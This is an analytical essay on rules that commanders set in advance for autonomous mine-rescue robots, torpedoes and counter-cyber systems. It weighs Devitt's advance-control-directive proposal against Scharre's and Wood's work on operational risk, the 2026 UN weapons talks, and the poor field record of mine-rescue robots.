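# Rules set in advance for autonomous mine-rescue robots, torpedoes and counter-cyber systems

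## What a directive set in advance is, and why these three missions were named

A pre-set directive is a written set of permissions, limits and fallback actions that people fix before an autonomous system starts and that binds the system for as long as no human can intervene. Directives are needed when a machine must work out of reach or faster than a person can follow, because the people accountable for the result can then influence it only before the start. Radio carries poorly through rock, so a robot that has crawled past a rockfall to look for miners must find its own way. A torpedo that has lost its link to the submarine keeps running. A program that answers a network intrusion in milliseconds finishes before its operator has read the first alert.

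In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt proposed a form for a directive set in advance and offered these three missions as examples of where it would cause little controversy. She gave each mission one line. Judging whether they are good examples takes longer and requires defining a few terms first.

### Terms

Devitt uses "autonomous system" to mean a system that, once activated, can act without further intervention by an operator. The definition doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is or whether an operator can override it. Pre-set directives concern the narrower group of cases in which an override is no longer available or would be useless.

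An autonomous system can do damage without carrying a weapon. Devitt gives the example of a fleet of uncrewed underwater vehicles that crosses the ocean on a commander's authority and damages a protected reef or strays into another state's territorial waters on the way. Either would be an unintended harm, meaning harm to people, property or third states that the person who authorised the mission did not mean to cause. The term also covers harm from failing to act. She imagines an autonomous vessel that passes near a stranded boat full of civilians. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the vessel should help, and whether it should reveal its position to do so.

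*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense policy that officials cite as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. "Directive" here means standing policy for the whole department, not the orders for a single mission. States have not agreed on a common definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so the American one is often used outside the United States.

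Of the three systems, the Department of Defense policy can cover only the torpedo, and only when no operator is steering it. The policy excludes cyberspace capabilities, which rules out the counter-cyber program, as well as unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, which rules out the mine robot. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance over a wire.

The 2023 text may also soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the policy within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS. The same month, Senator Gallego (2026) asked whether such a short deadline left enough time to analyze the risks to American troops, including friendly fire. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security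 published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which complains that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate its subcategories. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so anyone who relies on the exact wording should check for a newer edition.

Rules of engagement (ROE) are easy to confuse with operating constraints. ROE are a military authority's orders to its forces about when, where, against what and how they may use force. They are addressed to people, who can interpret them. An operating constraint is a limit on area, time, target, action or rate that the system can check for itself while it runs. "Do not fire on neutral shipping" is a rule of engagement, and a machine can apply it only after someone has translated it into quantities the machine can measure, such as a line on a chart or a maximum running time. Much of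 the rule's meaning can be lost in that translation.

The Department of Defense asks for constraints of this kind. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must either terminate the engagement or get more input from the operator. A weapon with no link can only terminate the engagement, so whoever writes the orders has to choose its safe end state in advance. The safe end state is what the system does when its mission ends, its rules no longer fit or its links fail, such as stopping, returning or becoming inert.

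### Moving the deliberation to before the mission

Devitt begins by adopting an account in which a person is morally responsible for a decision only if she made it freely, knew the circumstances well enough to foresee the consequences, and had the capacity to act on her intent. Legal responsibility also requires a suitable connection between human and machine, so that an identifiable person directs what the system does and is accountable for it. An officer of any rank who cannot follow what her machines are doing lacks sufficient knowledge and capacity.

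A commander may have too many systems running at once to follow them all, such as a swarm of robots. Devitt would have planners break the swarm's decision-making into parts before the operation, simulate it at high speed under a range of risks, and show the commander how the results vary. A single cyber countermeasure can act too fast for anyone to follow, so the simulation should slow events down until people can work through each decision, including the probabilities. A vehicle on long-range undersea surveillance does almost nothing for long stretches and the overseer's mind wanders, so the simulation should speed the voyage up until decisions arrive at a pace a person can judge.

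Training people to decide faster helps with quick, practised responses, as it does for fighter pilots. But Devitt argues that reflective reasoning does not speed up in the same way, and that tired people under stress are bad at it. She also expects that operators who can never keep up with their machines will lose their sense of being in charge, and may hold back from intervening to avoid blame, even when things are going badly.

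Her remedy is to do the reflective part in advance. A commander works through scenarios at a human pace with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists, decision scientists and people who know the operation. They record the outcome in what she calls an advance control directive (ACD), which the commander signs and answers for. She sketches nine headings for its contents, from a description of the machine to the records it must keep. She thinks of the document as a contract. If the mission goes wrong, investigators can compare what the machine did with what the commander authorised. She concedes that a contract may not fully explain behaviour that nobody designed and emerges only in operation. She also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough to satisfy the law.

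The pressure towards very fast systems has grown since she wrote. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets but did not publish it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg reporters who reviewed the document found the statement that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it contains no such guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If that policy ever changes, something like an ACD would have to do much of what the human in the loop does now.

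Devitt's examples do not all fit the problem she describes. Her three difficulties concern number and pace, but she defines the ACD as governing systems that are out of contact with humans, who cannot intervene during a specified period. Counter-cyber work is clearly a case of excessive speed. A mine robot moves slowly enough for an operator to follow, but rock blocks the signal. A torpedo with a broken wire has much the same problem. Replaying such a mission faster or slower does little to help, because the commander does not know what the machine will meet.

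### The list and the two reasons

Devitt gives three examples of "less controversial directives", saying they involve "less chance of unintended harms and more certainty in the operational environment". They are "Rules for robots sent into underground tunnels to find and help rescue miners", "Rules for smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship" and "Rules for autonomous counter-cyber operations". She does not argue for any of the three individually or say which of her two reasons supports which mission.

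These reasons do not obviously support all three missions. Conditions in a collapsed mine are uncertain, and rescuers want a robot partly because they no longer know what the tunnels look like. The small chance that the robot hurts anyone is a better argument for using it. Open water may be simpler than a city street, but a torpedo that can disable a ship can also kill the people aboard. The phrase "counter-cyber operations" covers everything from cutting off one infected laptop in the defender's own office to disabling a server in a foreign country, and Devitt does not say where in that range her confidence stops. Elsewhere in the chapter she gives "autonomous cyber offensive when a threat threshold is met" as an example of action too fast for humans.

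The torpedo is also an awkward example because disabling a ship with one is already applying force. Directly after the list, Devitt asks whether an ACD could also authorise "more controversial objectives", by which she means selecting a target and applying force. The charitable reading is that a commander has already picked the ship and the weapon only has to find and hit it, as "sent to disable a ship" suggests. If so, it matters a great deal whether the weapon can tell that ship from others nearby.

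Devitt holds that an autonomous weapon ought to have an ACD if and only if people consider the weapon justified in a particular case. The ACD sets out that justification and opens it to scrutiny. She does not promote any specific use of such weapons, and she leaves the legal and ethical requirements for each deployment to others. An ACD cannot supply the justification it records, so a commander could prepare a flawless one for an attack that should never take place. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position Devitt contrasts with that of the militaries, wants effective human supervision of these weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation. A weapon that no one can reach does not meet that requirement, even if its ACD is good.

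Devitt writes that the three examples show autonomy can be justified, so any problem lies in the particular objective, means or action. This is a modest claim that one sound example is enough to prove, and the mine robot is probably such an example. But justifying the mine robot does not justify the torpedo. If the objectives and means determine whether autonomy is justified, each mission has to be defensible on its own objectives and means, and the chapter does not make that argument.

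### The medical model and its poor record

Devitt wanted a legal precedent for her contract in which a decision made at time *t*ₘ validly directs what others do at a later time *t*ₙ. The consequences may include serious harm and death, and the person who made the decision is responsible for them. She found this precedent in the advance care directive, a document in which patients set out which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. These directives emerged in the 1970s, when patients wanted a way to refuse treatment near the end of life, such as tube feeding or cardiopulmonary resuscitation.

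Medical practice shows how a decision made in advance can still be a person's own. A directive carries more legal weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them at length with an expert team. It is given less credence after a single conversation, and misleading or insufficient information can undermine its validity. Devitt applies this to command, arguing that an officer whose staff gave her partial information to suit an agenda has not freely agreed to what the machine later does and cannot bear moral responsibility for it.

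The two situations may not be alike, because the patient risks her own life while the commander signs from safety. Devitt answers that commanders do run risks, since they may bear moral and legal responsibility for what follows and may suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having been party to something wrong. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't address what seems the larger difference, which is that a patient decides what others may do to her own body, while a commander decides what a machine may do to other people. The medical document gets its authority from the patient's consent, and the crew of the target ship have not consented.

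Devitt herself reports the most damaging evidence against the model. Advance care directives have shown some use, for example with dementia patients and with elderly patients in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. But overall she finds "a wealth of evidence that they fail to be linked to outcomes of importance", and she cites a 2020 article in which the physician R. Sean Morrison called them clear, simple and wrong. Decisions near the end of life do not follow a logical sequence, and they shift quickly as the patient's condition changes. Hardly any advance conversation is detailed enough to cover the combinations of disease, prognosis and treatment that arise. Devitt tells militaries to take the lesson seriously and gives military examples. The Prussian field marshal Moltke held that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force,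 and at Goose Green, in the Falklands War, a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

She replies that "autonomous systems are not human beings and they can be limited". Planners may be able to identify some functions for which they can foresee acceptable behaviour, and authorise only those. The machine will not deviate from the agreement or act beyond its permissions.

This is partly right, since a robot that can only crawl, listen and report gives its planners far fewer combinations to think about than a failing body gives a doctor. But advance care directives failed because circumstances arose that the documents had not foreseen, not because doctors or patients strayed from them, and restricting the machine does not restrict the circumstances. A machine that cannot deviate will apply an obsolete rule exactly, whereas a doctor or a relative at the bedside could at least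 notice that the patient never had this situation in mind. Devitt partly sees the difficulty, since she concludes from Goose Green that autonomous systems, like commanders, need to be agile. However, they can be agile only among alternatives that somebody foresaw and wrote down.

The reply also gives no method for choosing the subset or for deciding what should happen at its edge. Stopping, the obvious fallback, can cause harm. A robot that stops in the only passage may block the rescuers behind it, and a cyber defence that stops during an intrusion lets the intruder carry on. Any fallback also requires the machine to recognise that it has reached the edge. Devitt describes a ground vehicle whose sensor reports with 95 per cent confidence that an enemy truck is ahead. The figure measures how well the image fits the model that the developers trained, and it can stay just as high when fog makes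 every vehicle look like a truck or when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels. She notes that getting a system to recognise when its own readings are untrustworthy may be an intractable problem. A limit on trucks is of little use in that situation, because the machine still classifies itself as within the limit.

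## How to judge whether a mission suits rules set in advance

Devitt's two reasons, a smaller chance of unintended harm and a more certain environment, are verdicts on a mission. Planners who want to check such a verdict need questions they can answer before the start, from a chart, a test record or a count of what usually passes through the area. These seven cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Who else can be present?
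2. Can the system recognise its target or task by signs that its sensors read?
3. How far can the effect spread, and can anyone undo it?
4. How long does the permission run, and over what area?
5. Is there a safe end state?
6. Is an adversary trying to deceive the system?
7. Can people rehearse the mission realistically?

The questions are in a deliberate order. If nobody else can be present, the system hardly needs to recognise anything. If planners are unsure who might turn up, giving the system permission to act for only a short time makes up for much of that doubt. The questions about deception and rehearsal come last because they determine how far planners can trust their other answers.

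### Good and bad answers

The best assurance that nobody else will be present is a reason they can't be, such as a guarded perimeter, that will still hold when the machine arrives. Having seen no one there is poor assurance, because people may arrive later. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre thought that militaries could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles in places without civilians, such as undersea, if they restricted the operation enough in time and space. This supports using a torpedo against a submarine in deep water more than against a ship, because merchant crews and passengers also travel on the surface.

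Recognition depends on whether the target has a physical sign that the things around it lack. Nathan Wood (2026), of the Hamburg University of Technology, describes an anti-tank weapon that combines radar with readings of engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not reliably from a bulldozer or a heavy farm machine. The weapon can therefore apply the description "a heavy vehicle with a powerful engine" but not "an enemy vehicle", because no sensor measures whose side the driver is on. A high confidence score does not make up for a missing sign. Scharre cites an experiment in which people saw only static or wavy lines in a set of patterns, but image classifiers labelled them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

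Some effects stay contained and can be reversed, as when a program disconnects one laptop and a technician reconnects it an hour later. Others are permanent, like the sinking of a ship, or spread, like code that copies itself to machines its author didn't know about. Many cases lie between these extremes. Planners should be wary of calling an effect reversible just because the equipment will work again, because the interruption itself can matter, as when doctors at a hospital have no access to records for the hour its network is down.

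A time limit should end the mission before the information that justified it becomes unreliable. If the planners' picture of an area is reliable for two hours, a six-hour permission lets the machine act for four hours on information that may be out of date. The limit should also be a number that the system can compare with its own clock or position. "Until the task is complete" is a bad limit because a machine that cannot find its target may never complete the task.

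The safe end state has to be safe for whoever is nearby at that moment. Scharre sorts uncrewed weapons by what they may do after losing contact. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people authorised beforehand and doesn't use lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" weapon may also use limited lethal force in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets as they appear. Scharre classes today's torpedoes as fail-safe. Because even a fail-safe weapon may finish its attack, a planner who wants the weapon to become inert when its link breaks needs a stricter standard.

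A mission suits rules set in advance better if no adversary is trying to fool the machine, as in a collapsed tunnel. In a war or on a network, planners have to assume there is one. An adversary can break into the software or feed it false data, but can also leave the machine intact and exploit its predictable behaviour, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. Rules set in advance can expose a machine to this because they are meant to make it predictable. For example, if a defence disconnects any computer that behaves in a certain way, an intruder who learns the rule can make a computer the defender badly needs behave that way. Such rules are still tolerable if triggering them on purpose would gain the adversary nothing.

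Rehearsal is realistic when the same system runs many times in similar conditions, with things going wrong. It is weak when the people who made the assumptions also built the simulation. Even careful testing misses the effects of well-known things, such as the international date line. Scharre recounts that eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed it on their first deployment to the Pacific. Wood adds a condition that planners can apply at once: the system must not learn during the mission, because learning would make it different from the system people rehearsed with.

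### The arithmetic

The answers about presence and recognition combine into a first estimate:

*expected wrongful actions = non-targets met × false alarm rate*

The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the detector wrongly reports as targets. A second line turns wrongful actions into harm:

*expected harm = expected wrongful actions × harm of each error × errors possible before anyone can stop the system*

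The last factor covers the wrong actions that follow from a single false alarm, including the first, until someone or something halts the system. It is easy to count the same errors twice here. Suppose a security program inspects 10,000 legitimate connections and wrongly reports one in 5,000 as hostile, so the expected number of false alarms is two. If each false alarm makes the program block one office for an hour, the expected harm is two office-hours. If the program copies every block to all 30 of the company's offices before an administrator can cancel it, the expected harm rises to 60 office-hours, even though the detector's error rate is the same.

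The first line also shows why planners can often prevent more wrongful attacks by moving a mission than by improving the sensor. Suppose a drone with several missiles uses Wood's sensor and mistakes one in ten heavy farm machines for tanks. If it flies over 30 of these machines during the day, its owners should expect three wrongful attacks. If it flies at night, when only one machine is left in the fields, they should expect 0.1. Halving the false alarm rate might take years of engineering and would only reduce the daytime figure to 1.5.

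People misjudge small error rates when the number of encounters is large. Scharre gives the example of a weapon with a tested 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking its own side, which a policymaker might consider fairly safe. A US Defense Science Board task force estimated that Patriot air-defence batteries could have had millions of encounters with friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At that rate, two million encounters would produce 200 attacks on friendly aircraft.

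The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, which is one in a million if we again assume two million encounters. But the batteries made only 11 engagements in the campaign, so 18 per cent of engagements hit their own side, a share that Army investigators called unacceptable. This share is much higher than the rate per encounter because real missiles were very rare among everything the radars tracked (a low base rate). A planner should ask for both figures, using the rate per encounter to estimate how many accidents to expect and the share of wrong engagements to judge how far to trust the system when it fires.

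Neither formula covers the unintended harm a system causes by failing to act. That harm is the number of real targets or tasks present, multiplied by the share the system misses and the harm per miss. A missed target may be a military setback, whereas a robot that fails to hear a survivor can leave that person to die. A detector set to report fainter signs will usually miss less but raise more false alarms. A directive has to fix that setting in advance, and a setting that suits a search is often wrong for an attack.

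The estimates depend on rates that can be badly wrong. Scharre recalls that after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100, among engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. An estimate of expected harm based on such a figure could be off by a factor of a thousand. Testing narrows the range slowly, because a team needs about 30,000 independent trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000. The result holds only for the conditions of the trials.

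### Scharre's account of operational risk

Scharre's study compares autonomous weapons with similar weapons that wait for a person to approve each target, and his argument depends on the last factor in the formula. He argues that operators control an autonomous system in two ways. They can predict how it will behave in a given place, and so keep it out of places where it would fail, and they can correct it once it begins to fail. He calls the harm it could do before that correction its damage potential. Damage potential grows with the hazard of the task, the speed of the system and the delay before a person can respond, and for weapons also with ammunition and range. Someone who signs a pre-set directive gives up the ability to correct the system during the mission and relies entirely on prediction.

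He illustrates this with four anti-radar weapons that could all use the same seeker and make the same mistake. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has already chosen, so a faulty seeker has little time and space to find something else. The Harpy, a munition that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it, can stay up for more than two and a half hours. It is more likely to come across a wrong target, and its operators may be unable to recall it, but it can destroy only one target. The other two weapons are hypothetical drones. One needs a remote controller to approve each radar, so it is limited in much the same way as the HARM. The other needs no approval and could stay aloft for 8 to 24 hours, attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

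On this comparison, a torpedo is closest to the HARM or the Harpy, depending on how widely it may search. Each torpedo carries one warhead, so it can make only one fatal error before correction. A cyber program's errors are not limited by ammunition. The closest case in Scharre's study is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Investigators and researchers dispute what started it, but several analyses agree that automated trading programs at least made it worse. Regulators have since pursued circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre points out that no outside authority can pause a war in this way, so militaries must build their own means of stopping their systems.

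Human involvement prevented neither of the Patriot shoot-downs, but it allowed crews to halt the system after each mistake. In the first, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew trusted the classification and authorised the shot. Commanders then kept the batteries on standby. A little over a week later, a false missile track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference, led an operator to bring a battery to "ready". The battery was in an automatic firing mode, so it fired, and the missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F-18. Scharre thinks a Patriot that no one could halt could have gone on to shoot down many more aircraft. This is speculation, but it gets some support from an incident the day after the Tornado was lost, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar first.

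He also argues that many machines can fail at once, because identical machines share the same software flaw, while people make mistakes in different ways. If 100 machines each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, the expected number of failures is one, whether they fail independently or all together. But the chance of losing control of all 100 is practically nil if they fail independently, and 1 in 100 if they share the flaw. Expected harm doesn't reflect this difference, so planners who send out a fleet also need to look at the worst case.

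Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that failures in complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another are rare but, over a long enough time, inevitable. He thinks the military need must be quite high to justify the risk of using autonomous weapons, and he wants militaries to count the risk of going without them too. His main comparison is with a supervised version, so it is less useful when rock or water rules out supervision. But he notes that communication is rarely all or nothing, and that a short-range link to a person in a nearby vehicle may carry enough data to approve a target. Planners should find out what even a poor link would require before they decide that a directive has to replace it.

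### Harm that somebody intended

The expected-harm formula counts only unintended harm, so a torpedo that sinks the right ship and kills everyone aboard scores zero. Devitt's phrase "less chance of unintended harms" also leaves out intended harm. A mission can cause little unintended harm because it does little harm of any kind or because it harms only its intended targets, and those are different reasons for calling it uncontroversial.

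The seven questions cannot justify an attack. Planners should first ask whether the ship is a military objective and whether anyone ought to be attacking it. If the answer to either is no, the attack is wrong, and a better sensor only makes it more likely to succeed. Planners should also write down the deaths they expect and intend, separately from the accidents they hope to avoid. Otherwise, the officer who signs a report of low risk may think that few people will die.

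### The limits that the Red Cross and the UN experts propose

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would settle some of these questions by prohibition. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, it wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Its proposed restrictions cover the types of target, the duration and area of use, and human supervision. Limits on duration and area address how far a permission runs, and limits on targets bear on both recognition and presence. A ban on unpredictable weapons would make rehearsal a condition of use. The ban on targeting people would probably not cover torpedoes, because they aim at ships, even when those ships have people aboard.

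The ICRC's proposal and the idea of a pre-set directive differ on supervision. Wood argues that a person can keep meaningful control without supervising, by choosing the time, the place and the description of the target beforehand. He compares this to an office thermostat that he can set only in the morning. If a colleague with a medical condition visits in the afternoon and the room is too cold for him, the thermostat was still under control, and the fault lies with the person who forgot the visit. He adds that a strict demand for human control over each attack would also outlaw anti-missile systems that militaries have used for decades.

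Wood makes a good case that it is reasonable to hold the person who set the limits answerable for the result, assuming users act in good faith and know what their system cannot do. But the colleague is still ill, and clear responsibility does not replace supervision, which would have let someone turn up the heating. Wood's argument about whose mistake it was therefore does not weaken Scharre's argument about damage potential, which concerns how much harm follows a mistake.

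States have been discussing such limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) adopted a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. The group's earlier draft, *Rolling text* (2025), defined a lethal autonomous weapon system much as the US Department of Defense does, so the elements, like the American policy, matter chiefly for the torpedo.

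The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarising the adopted text a week later. Its elements affirm that the law of armed conflict applies, set out prohibitions, and require control and human judgement. They also contain measures on responsibility and on reducing risk over a weapon's life. People must be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, a requirement that underlies the risk measures and comes close to calling for a rehearsal in the conditions of the mission.

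Whether a weapon falls under the text can depend on how people describe the target. Before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair distinguished a group of targets picked by personnel, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. Only the class brings a weapon within the definition. On that reading, an order to attack "one of those three ships" differs from an order to attack "any frigate in this area", even if the same torpedo carries out both. But the chair also said that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its purpose. A torpedo able to search a class of ships may therefore count even when its commander has picked the ship.

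At the same session, Türkiye said for the record that it understood the elements to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand, without requiring constant direct control. This closely matches a pre-set directive. Türkiye was speaking only for itself, and although no other delegation responded, silence late in a negotiation is weak evidence of agreement.

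The adopted text is weaker than its drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for changes to provisions that had wide support. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or the design and development of weapons, and it drops a reference to ethical considerations. An earlier draft, which Wood quotes, required that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible. The final version still requires that people can understand a weapon's effects, but this does not fully replace the earlier wording, because an officer may understand a weapon well enough to know that she cannot predict its effects.

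### The review conference of November 2026

The experts left the next step to the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken the definition of these weapons and defended the draft's prohibitions. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding instrument with a ban on weapons that target people. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations.

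AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to Anews, the expert group has a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 and is due to recommend what legal form an instrument should take when that mandate ends. A binding protocol is still possible but has not been promised.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the binding approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Russia had said in September that human control matters but that each state should decide its form, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on weapons it believes can reduce harm. Laura Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, written for a women's peace organisation that campaigns for a treaty, reports that in March the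 US delegation refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Requiring good faith from the person who launches a weapon doesn't limit how long the weapon runs or how far it travels.

The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call to negotiate the month before, in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The campaigners had also described how a majority of the parties, 65 or more, can get round the consensus rule by calling a negotiating conference after a written proposal. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of negotiations, which would be enough if all of them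 voted that way. But a treaty made that way might not bind the states that build most of these weapons. For now, existing law and national policy govern a torpedo's directive, and neither sets a numerical limit on false alarms.

### Does risk belong to the type of mission or to the occasion?

If the number of bystanders depends on the place and time, no type of mission seems to have a fixed level of risk. Devitt's list names three types without a place or date, so on this objection it is neither right nor wrong. Wood's anti-tank weapon supports the objection, because the same machine with the same software and warhead is acceptable in open country where only tanks move, but probably unacceptable beside a building site. Lawyers also consider specific circumstances. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops that a UN research institute held during the experts' last session, and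 all four posed legal questions about detailed scenarios rather than weapons in general.

The objection is correct for part of the formula. The number of non-targets depends entirely on the occasion. The false alarm rate depends partly on the machine and partly on the occasion, since it changes with the weather, the enemy's decoys and the mixture of objects nearby. A manufacturer's figure from a desert test range is therefore a poor guide to the false alarm rate in a harbour.

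A system's design largely fixes the upper limits on how much harm each error can do and how many errors can happen before someone corrects them. A torpedo with a live warhead can sink a ship wherever it is launched, while a slow robot with a camera and a microphone cannot. A type of mission can therefore have an upper limit on its harm even though it has no single level of risk. Calling a type low-risk means that this limit is low enough for almost any place where people would want to use it. That is at least plausible for an unarmed search robot. It is false for a torpedo, which can sink whatever ship it hits, so torpedoes can at most be called suitable for some waters at some times. For counter-cyber programs, the limit depends on where the program may act and whether it can spread, so the category is too broad for a single verdict.

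Planners can use their judgement of the type to decide how carefully to check the occasion. A brief check may be enough for a system with a low ceiling. For one with a high ceiling, the approval has to specify the place and hours, and lapse when the facts behind it change. Wood suggests sending his anti-tank weapon out at night, when farmers are extremely unlikely to be on their machines. But many farmers work until well after dark during harvest, so an approval that relies on their absence would have to lapse then.

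## Robots sent into a mine to find trapped miners

The mine rescue is the easiest to justify of the three missions that Devitt lists. The robot goes in to help, and nobody underground gains anything by deceiving it. A mine has few entrances and police can guard them to keep passers-by out, so the robot will meet only rescuers and people who need rescuing.

The alternative to sending a robot to scout beyond a rockfall is to send people. After an explosion or fire, rescue teams set up a base in fresh air and walk in with breathing apparatus, gas detectors and lifelines. At the Crandall Canyon coal mine in Utah in August 2007, six miners and later three rescue workers died, according to the trade magazine Uncrewed Systems. The three rescuers were digging towards the miners, which a scouting robot could not have done for them, so the case is better evidence of the danger to rescuers than of how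 many of them a robot would save.

A robot sent to rescue miners can also harm them. Its motors can ignite methane. It can bring down loose rock, open a door that was keeping smoke away from survivors, block the only passage or run over an injured miner in the dark. It can also lead rescuers to believe that a tunnel is empty when someone is lying in it, and they would have no sign of the mistake at the time.

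### The record since 2001

Shoureshi, Kravitz and colleagues (2009), in *Mobile robots in mine rescue and recovery*, counted 525 US mining disasters with five or more deaths between 1900 and 2007, and 12,823 deaths in all. They wanted robots to search ahead of rescue teams and report hazards. Their co-author Robin Murphy, a roboticist, later counted how often robots had reached disasters of any kind. CRASAR's *Soma Turkey Mine Disasters* (2014), a post from the rescue-robot centre she worked with, lists 28 disasters between 2001 and 2013 with robots in use or on site, 12 of them in underground mines. Responders had a robot on site but could not use it in three of the 12 mine disasters and one of the 16 others, though these numbers are small.

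The individual cases are discouraging. At the Sago mine in West Virginia in January 2006, where 12 of 13 trapped men died, rescuers sent in a tracked robot called V2. According to *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* (2026), an interview study by researchers at several American universities, its cable tangled and it lost power within 12 metres. The study relies on older accounts for this and names a different owner for the robot than government engineers do, so the distance is uncertain. At Beaconsfield in Australia the same year, the tunnels were too tight for the robot engineers had brought, and rescuers got two men out alive without it.

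At Crandall Canyon, workers got only one mobile robot down a borehole to the mine floor, where it travelled no more than about two metres, according to Scientific American's *Robot-Assisted Rescuers Seek Answers in Wake of Utah Mine Collapse*. At Pike River in New Zealand in November 2010, water got into an army bomb-disposal robot, which broke down about 550 metres into the access tunnel. A second explosion soon afterwards ended any hope of finding the 29 missing men alive.

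The most recent large deployment followed the explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi, China, on 22 May 2026, which killed at least 82 of the 247 people underground. Global Times' *Robots deployed in Shanxi mine gas explosion rescue* (2026) describes robots with gas sensors and live cameras that entered places rescuers could not reach. Two people were still missing when the robots went in, and neither Global Times nor the AFP report in Geo News' *China rescuers search for missing after mine blast kills 82* (2026) reports that a robot found them. People's Daily Online's *China develops its first exoskeleton robot for mine emergency rescue* (2026) describes a powered suit for human rescuers, now in industrial trials, that helps the wearer carry or drag up to 80 kilograms.

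No robot appears to have found a living miner so far. The closest thing to direct testimony is from one of the ten rescuers and specialists in the interview study, who said, "we've never been successful with a robot yet", though this is one person's view and depends on what counts as success. Robots have been useful as scouts. An MSHA official told International Coal News that the teams who entered the Excel No. 3 mine after V2 surveyed it were glad to have seen the conditions on video first. For now, the case for mine robots is that they spare rescuers some exposure to danger.

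The record also contains little evidence about autonomy, because people steered most of these machines. V2's operator controls it through a fibre-optic cable, and at Liushenyu the operators went underground with the robots. Most of the evidence on robots that find their own way comes from abandoned mines and a competition.

### The competition final of 2021

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended its three-year Subterranean Challenge in September 2021 with a course in a Kentucky cavern that combined tunnels, urban structures and caves. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including mannequins representing survivors, phones, backpacks and gas-filled rooms. A team scored a point each time it named an object correctly and reported its position to within five metres. DARPA allowed each team only 45 reports to discourage guessing.

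*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning run, in which CERBERUS found 23 of the 40 objects. The Australian-led team CSIRO Data61 also scored 23 and lost on a tie-break. The other six teams scored between 2 and 18. CERBERUS used all 45 of its reports, so 22 earned no points. Its miss rate of 17 in 40 is not the rate at which robots overlook people, because the objects included drills and ropes as well as mannequins, and some of those missed were in places the robots never reached. Even so, the top two teams each missed over two-fifths of the objects on a prepared course.

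Each team had one human supervisor. The four walking robots of CERBERUS chose their own paths, but the supervisor gave them areas to explore and decided which of their finds to report. CSIRO's operator could choose any level of control from manual steering to full autonomy, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022). The results therefore show how robots performed when they worked alone for some minutes at a time under a busy supervisor.

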